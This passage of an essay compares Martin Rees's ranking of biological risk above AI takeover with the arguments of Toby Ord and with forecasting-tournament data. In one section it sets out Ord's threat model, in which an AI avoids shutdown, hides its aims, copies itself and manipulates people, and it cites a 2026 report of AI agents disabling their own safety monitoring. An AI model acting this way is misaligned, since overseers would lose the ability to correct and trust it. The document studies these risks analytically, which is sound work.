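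Slow adoption is a stronger reason to expect slow effects than the levelling-off argument, because it doesn't require progress to stop. It only partly supports Rees's doubts about an early takeover. If hospitals, banks and armies are slow to hand decisions to AI, there is less for AI systems to seize. But slow adoption by most organisations doesn't protect against a takeover if a few powerful ones adopt AI quickly, and AI companies are adopting it fastest of all.

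### Would superior machines want to take over?

If progress doesn't level off in time, Rees's ranking depends on what happens after superintelligent machines arrive. Suppose they were certain to arrive within twenty years. Biology would then remain the larger danger only if the chance of takeover, given their arrival, were smaller than the chance of a biological catastrophe in the same period. If the biological risk were 1% a year, the chance of takeover would have to be below 18%, and if it were 0.1% a year, below 2%. These limits would double if the machines had only an even chance of arriving.

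Rees argues that an AI takeover is unlikely. He told the Future of Life Institute that biological evolution favoured aggression along with intelligence, because our ancestors had to compete to survive. Machines develop through what he called "intelligent design", so they might become more and more intelligent without becoming aggressive.

Rees is right that a machine can be intelligent without being aggressive. But an unaggressive machine can still be dangerous, just as a company that drains a marsh can kill the frogs without meaning them any harm. Rees has acknowledged this danger. In his 2015 essay, he worried that a hyper-computer with a mind of its own might treat people as an encumbrance or have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", meaning unrelated to what we want.

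In 2018, interviewer Ariel Conn noticed this gap and asked Rees about machines that were extremely competent but badly programmed. Rees replied that people deserve an explanation when an algorithm affects their credit rating or sends them to prison, and then talked about driverless cars. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't answer Conn's question.

In answer to her previous question, Rees had said that the order in which technologies arrive matters, a point he credited to Conn's colleagues. A powerful computer that goes rogue would be bad news, but one that arrives early and stays under control could help prevent the misuse of biotechnology, the danger he ranks highest.

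### The long run

Rees is much less sceptical about what machines will do beyond the next few decades. In the 2015 essay he wrote that people who disagree about AI differ over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He thought nearly everyone expects machines to overtake us at one human skill after another, though the cautious expect it to take centuries instead of decades. To an astronomer that difference is trivial, because the Sun has about 6 billion years left.

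Rees thinks machines will eventually prevail because chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of "wet" organic brains, and ours may already be close to those limits. Silicon computers don't have these limits and can also change much faster. Darwinian evolution takes on the order of a million years to produce a new species, while people who redesign themselves, or machines that redesign machines, might need only one or a few centuries.

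Rees's account of how machines prevail starts with adventurers on Mars. They will be badly adapted to the planet and out of reach of regulators on Earth, so they will have the motive and the freedom to alter themselves with genetic engineering and implants. Within a few centuries they could become a new species. Some of their descendants may become entirely electronic. They would then not need air, might prefer weightlessness, and would live long enough to travel between the stars.

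Rees has given different accounts of where machines will come to dominate. In the 2015 lecture he thought it likely that machines would "gain dominance on Earth". In his 2017 talk *Curtains For Us All?*, he said that the post-human era was "probably not going to start here on Earth", and in 2019 he said that machine supremacy in space would come fastest "and should worry us less". The later statements are much less worrying for people who stay on Earth, but they don't quite contradict the earlier one, since machines could begin on Mars and dominate the Earth later.

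Rees says in Futurism's *Eminent Astrophysicist Issues a Dire Warning on AI and Alien Life* that it is "quite likely that within a few centuries, machines will have taken over". This is consistent with his doubts about a hostile takeover. The pioneers on Mars choose to change, and the machines are their descendants, so nothing there happens against human wishes.

### Whether anyone is at home

Rees doesn't think a future without humans would necessarily be bad. In The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025), he took the position in the title when interviewed by Daniel Faggella, who hosts a series on what should come after humanity. Faggella summarises Rees's view as being that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that build their own successors, and that the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse future, not to lose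 our species.

The "if" in that title matters a great deal to Rees, because a machine might outperform us at everything and still be what philosophers call a zombie, with no awareness. He told Conn that when he wrote a newspaper article about such a future, some readers were delighted that there would be deeper intellects than ours. Others thought the machines might be zombies and found it very sad that nothing would be left to appreciate the beauty of the universe.

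Rees has not been consistent about how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious. In the 2015 essay he wrote that once robots could sense and interpret the world as well as we do, we would have no more reason to call them zombies than to call other people zombies. By 2018 he treated it as an open question whether a computer with superhuman abilities would be conscious. The later position seems better, because we infer that other people are conscious partly from the fact that they have brains like ours, which computers lack.

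This changes what he can count as an existential catastrophe. If conscious machines replaced us, much of the potential he values would survive, and perhaps grow, but all of it would be lost if the machines were unconscious. Someone who cares above all about human beings would call both outcomes catastrophes. So part of Rees's disagreement with people who fear AI most is about what would be worth saving, and no forecast can settle that. The uncertainty about consciousness also gives him a reason for patience, because if we can't yet tell whether a machine is conscious, we can't yet know whether to step aside for it.

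### The 2023 signature

Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not rank these risks or give a probability or date, so a person who thinks pandemics are far more likely than an AI takeover in the next twenty years can consistently sign it. Tsimerman also signed it and gave up mathematics for AI safety three years later, while Rees continued to put biological threats first.

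In 2020, Rees told Carroll that, apart from some "rather crazy" scenarios from particle physics, it was very hard to imagine anything that would wipe out all human beings. That is harder to reconcile with the statement he signed three years later, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He may have changed his mind, as many people did after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

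But he may also have thought the risk very small and still worth much effort to reduce. He told Carroll that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of 90% of people, because it would also prevent everything that might have come later. He said a research centre that reduced the probability of such a disaster by one part in a thousand would be worthwhile. Gowers similarly calculates that lowering the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives on average, even counting only people alive now.

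In the 2015 lecture, Rees said the public might properly demand odds of disaster below one in a billion before allowing a physics experiment that threatened the whole Earth. By that strict standard, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from AI this century would be intolerable, but it would still be far too small for AI to replace pandemics as his top concern for the next twenty years.

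## How people who rank AI first answer Rees

Hardly anyone who ranks AI first seems to have argued the point with Rees in person. Ariel Conn came closest in 2018, when she interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute and asked about machines that are extremely competent but badly programmed. He didn't really answer. Other interviewers have let the ranking pass. In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Martin Rees*, Rees called biological and cyber threats "the two biggest concerns", and Fridman moved on to nuclear war. Daniel Faggella has interviewed Rees at least twice. In the earlier interview, Emerj's *Open-Minded Conversation May Be Our Best Bet for Survival*, Faggella didn't challenge the ranking but asked why Rees counts AI among the foremost existential risks. The later one, for The Trajectory, was about what should come after humanity.

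The two men who founded the Cambridge centre with Rees worry about AI more than he does, but they have put their views beside his and not against them. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, remarks in brackets that biotechnology gets most attention in Rees's work, and then explains why he himself sees "cause for concern" about AI. Jaan Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease, according to the University of Cambridge announcement of the centre. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018) he traced his concern to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and imagined one starting with an accident in an AI laboratory. (This is much like Rees's bio-error, with software in place of the virus.)

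So the arguments below are general ones. Their holders made them to other audiences, and they bear on Rees without being replies to him.

### What a pandemic leaves behind

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates on the other side in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He ranks AI first even though he takes pandemics seriously, considering them more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

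Ord's main reason is that a pandemic would probably leave survivors who were still in charge, because they would remain the most intelligent species on the planet. Once the disease had ended, nothing would be working to stop them rebuilding. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, he argues that humans' mental abilities let them choose their future, which chimpanzees and blackbirds can't do. If people built something far more intelligent than themselves, they would give up that control and might never get it back.

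Rees accepts the moral part of this argument, since he has said that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of 90% of people. His best answer is that a takeover could be a thousand times worse than a pandemic and still be less likely by 2040. That defends his ranking as a forecast, but he has also used the ranking as advice. He told Conn that "we should worry far more" about biology than about AI, and how much we should worry about something depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is.

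Measured by expected deaths, an AI takeover that killed everyone would deserve as much worry as an engineered pandemic even if it were far less likely. An assumption generous to Rees is a 46% chance over fifteen years of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million people, roughly the toll of Covid-19 on the higher estimates. That is about 9 million expected deaths. A takeover that killed all 8 billion of us would match that at a probability of a little over 0.1%, or about 0.03% if the biological risk is only 1% a year. Counting future generations would lower these probabilities much further. But a takeover might not kill anyone, and deaths would then be the wrong measure.

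Most people who rank AI first think its risk is well above 0.1%, and many sceptics think it is well below. The stakes argument can't settle who is right, but it does show that Rees's advice about worry holds only if the chance of takeover is very small, not just smaller than the chance of a pandemic.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the underlying rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was criticising the editors of *Nature* for urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he thanks Rees for comments. His crude upper limit on acceptable risk is the rate for commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. But we can use his rule only to decide which risks we may ignore, not to rank two risks that are both far above that limit, and Rees has never said that we may ignore AI.

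### The same fifteen years

Ord's figures cover a century, while Rees's ranking covers ten to twenty years. The simplest way to compare them is to assume that each risk is the same every year and work out its share for fifteen years:

- existential catastrophe from unaligned AI: 1 − 0.9^(15/100) ≈ 1.6%
- existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic: 1 − (29/30)^(15/100) ≈ 0.5%
- a biological disaster with a million casualties, at the 4% a year that Rees's 2003 bet implies: 1 − 0.96^15 ≈ 46%

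Rees's number is almost thirty times Ord's number for AI, but they don't conflict, because a million casualties is about one person in 8,000, far short of an existential catastrophe. Someone could believe all three figures if they thought that roughly one in ninety of Rees's disasters would become existential.

Spreading the risk evenly over the century is convenient but unrealistic, especially for AI. Ord wrote in 2020 that no existing system could do what a takeover requires, and that even people who urged caution thought AI with general human abilities was "decades, not years" away. So on his own view, the risk in the first fifteen years of his century should be much less than 1.6%. Someone who kept his 1 in 10 but accepted the much shorter forecasts of 2026 would have to place much more of the risk earlier, and the next fifteen years might then have more than an even share. The probability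 of takeover in Rees's near term therefore depends heavily on when very capable systems arrive, which can't be inferred from the century-long figure.

### What the forecasters thought

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that separated the dates and the severities. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and 80 experts. It published the results in 2023. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

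| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | Superforecasters | not given | not given | 0.8% |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | Superforecasters | not given | not given | 0.01% |

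If the superforecasters had spread their AI extinction risk evenly over the years, about a tenth of it, or 0.04%, would have fallen before the end of 2030. Their actual estimate for that period was about 400 times lower. The experts also put little risk in the early years, but by 2050 their total reaches what an even spread would give.

The tournament seems at first to count against Rees. Williams, who wrote up the biological results, reports that every group thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. So AI ranks ahead of biology even if extinction is given no extra weight.

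But those comparisons run to 2100. If the superforecasters' 0.8% risk from engineered pathogens is spread evenly over the period, the risk by the end of 2030 is about 0.08%, eight times their estimate for AI. By 2050 the pathogen risk is about 0.3%, and their estimate for AI is higher. On that reading, the superforecasters agreed with Rees about the next few years but disagreed about the middle of the century. The experts put the AI risk by 2030 at 0.35%, so they would not have ranked pathogens above AI even by that date unless they were also much more worried about pathogens than the superforecasters were.

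The definition of catastrophe doesn't suit Rees's claim either. It requires the deaths of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, so neither a laboratory virus that killed 20 million nor an AI takeover that left everyone alive would count. The institute asked the pathogen questions in surveys rather than in the main tournament because it feared that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biological-risk experts completed the final survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any pathogen, natural or engineered, was about 1%, more than eighty times the superforecasters' figure.

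The experts were not a neutral sample, since the Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. The superforecasters have a better-documented record, but it covers questions that resolve within a couple of years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds when they debated, even though the institute had offered money for persuading others. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a later study by the institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

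By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters and the experts had done about equally well, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, though these results are a poor test of anybody's views on extinction.

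All the tournament forecasts are also old, since the participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. In a later survey, the institute asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The institute did not ask about a much earlier arrival. After the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, it would be surprising if the same people still gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

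### An opponent that can respond

Ord treats AI as the worse danger in large part because a capable AI system might notice what people are doing to stop it and change its behaviour. A virus can mutate to evade a vaccine, but it can't find out that people are making one.

Ord's argument starts with systems that learn by seeking reward. Being switched off would prevent a system from earning more reward, so a sufficiently intelligent one would have a reason to avoid it, and to gain resources that make its goals easier to reach. People would predictably object, so it would also have a reason to hide its aims until they could no longer resist. In his account in Nautilus, Ord describes how the system might then copy itself, get money, and pay or manipulate people to act for it. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get other people to fight for them.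 If an AI could do the same, robots' inability to tie shoelaces would do little to reduce the danger.

None of this requires aggression. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, had made the same point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He warned against guessing what an AI would want by imagining a person in its place, and argued that an AI could destroy us without hating us because it had another use for the matter we are made of.

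Rees wrote the foreword to that book, though this doesn't mean he agreed with every chapter. In 2018 he was still giving AI's lack of aggression as a reason to doubt that it would take over.

Rees gave a better reply in his Emerj conversation with Faggella. He said that he was not an expert on AI, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence and a plan seemed to him less likely than one that would "blunder and cause mayhem entirely through malfunction". A blunder could do terrible damage, but a faulty machine doesn't resist repair. On this view, the first serious AI disasters will look like industrial accidents, and people will learn from them before anything worse happens.

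The disagreement is then about whether capable systems will resist correction. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that during 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases of its AI agents misbehaving, including some that weakened the company's own safety monitoring. These cases make it harder to believe that machines will only ever blunder. They are much weaker evidence for takeover, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may have no wider aim.

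Ord's point about concealment also makes his argument hard to test. If a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough, we should expect good behaviour from safe and dangerous systems alike. Ord may still be right, but someone who starts out doubtful, as Rees does, can wait a long time for evidence that would change his mind.

Rees could add that engineered pandemics involve agency too, since the fanatic who releases a pathogen plans the attack and can learn from a failed first attempt. But the fanatic's control ends with the release. After that, doctors and governments face a disease that may evolve but has no strategy, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would keep acting strategically.

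### When AI helps with the biology

The remaining argument is that the two dangers can't be ranked separately, because AI speeds up biology and spreads expertise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a version of this argument from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Rees has said something similar about computer networks. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a small group "empowered by AI" might now be able to carry out an attack on the electricity grid that would have needed a state in 2012.

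Evidence that AI helps novices much is still thin. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The models made no significant difference. According to Transformer, 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

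That makes a large effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If the groups were about equal in size, 5% to 7% means four or five people in each. If AI had doubled the number from five to ten, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The models are also more than a year old.

In spring 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The trial suggests that good answers don't quickly enable a beginner to do laboratory work, but they might be much more useful to someone who already has the skills.

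Anthropic has become more cautious in its judgments of newer models, but it is not alarmed. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological risk, which covers non-novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

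Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices, and simple arithmetic supports them. If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, a disgruntled specialist who had one chance in a hundred would gain a percentage point, while a novice who had one in a million would gain almost nothing. It would take 10,000 malicious novices to add as much risk as one malicious specialist. Amodei's fear about average people is therefore justified only if AI helps novices far more than specialists, or if there are a great many malicious novices.

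However, skilled people are not scarce. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Lack of motive seems to be at least as large a barrier as lack of knowledge, and AI doesn't obviously give people a motive.

Rees can welcome most of this, because if AI amplifies biological risk, it raises the danger he already puts first. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. One example is checking orders for synthetic DNA, which no American law required in February 2026.

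Rees can't maintain that worry about biology competes with worry about AI. If models do begin to give specialists serious help, restricting what the models will do guards against biological risk as much as AI risk. The two categories also overlap at the extreme. Some tournament teams listed biological weapons among the ways an AI system might kill people, and Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen when they estimated biological risk. A release that an AI system chose in order to gain control would belong under takeover. A forecaster who counted it under biology would make Rees's ranking look stronger for a reason he doesn't believe in.
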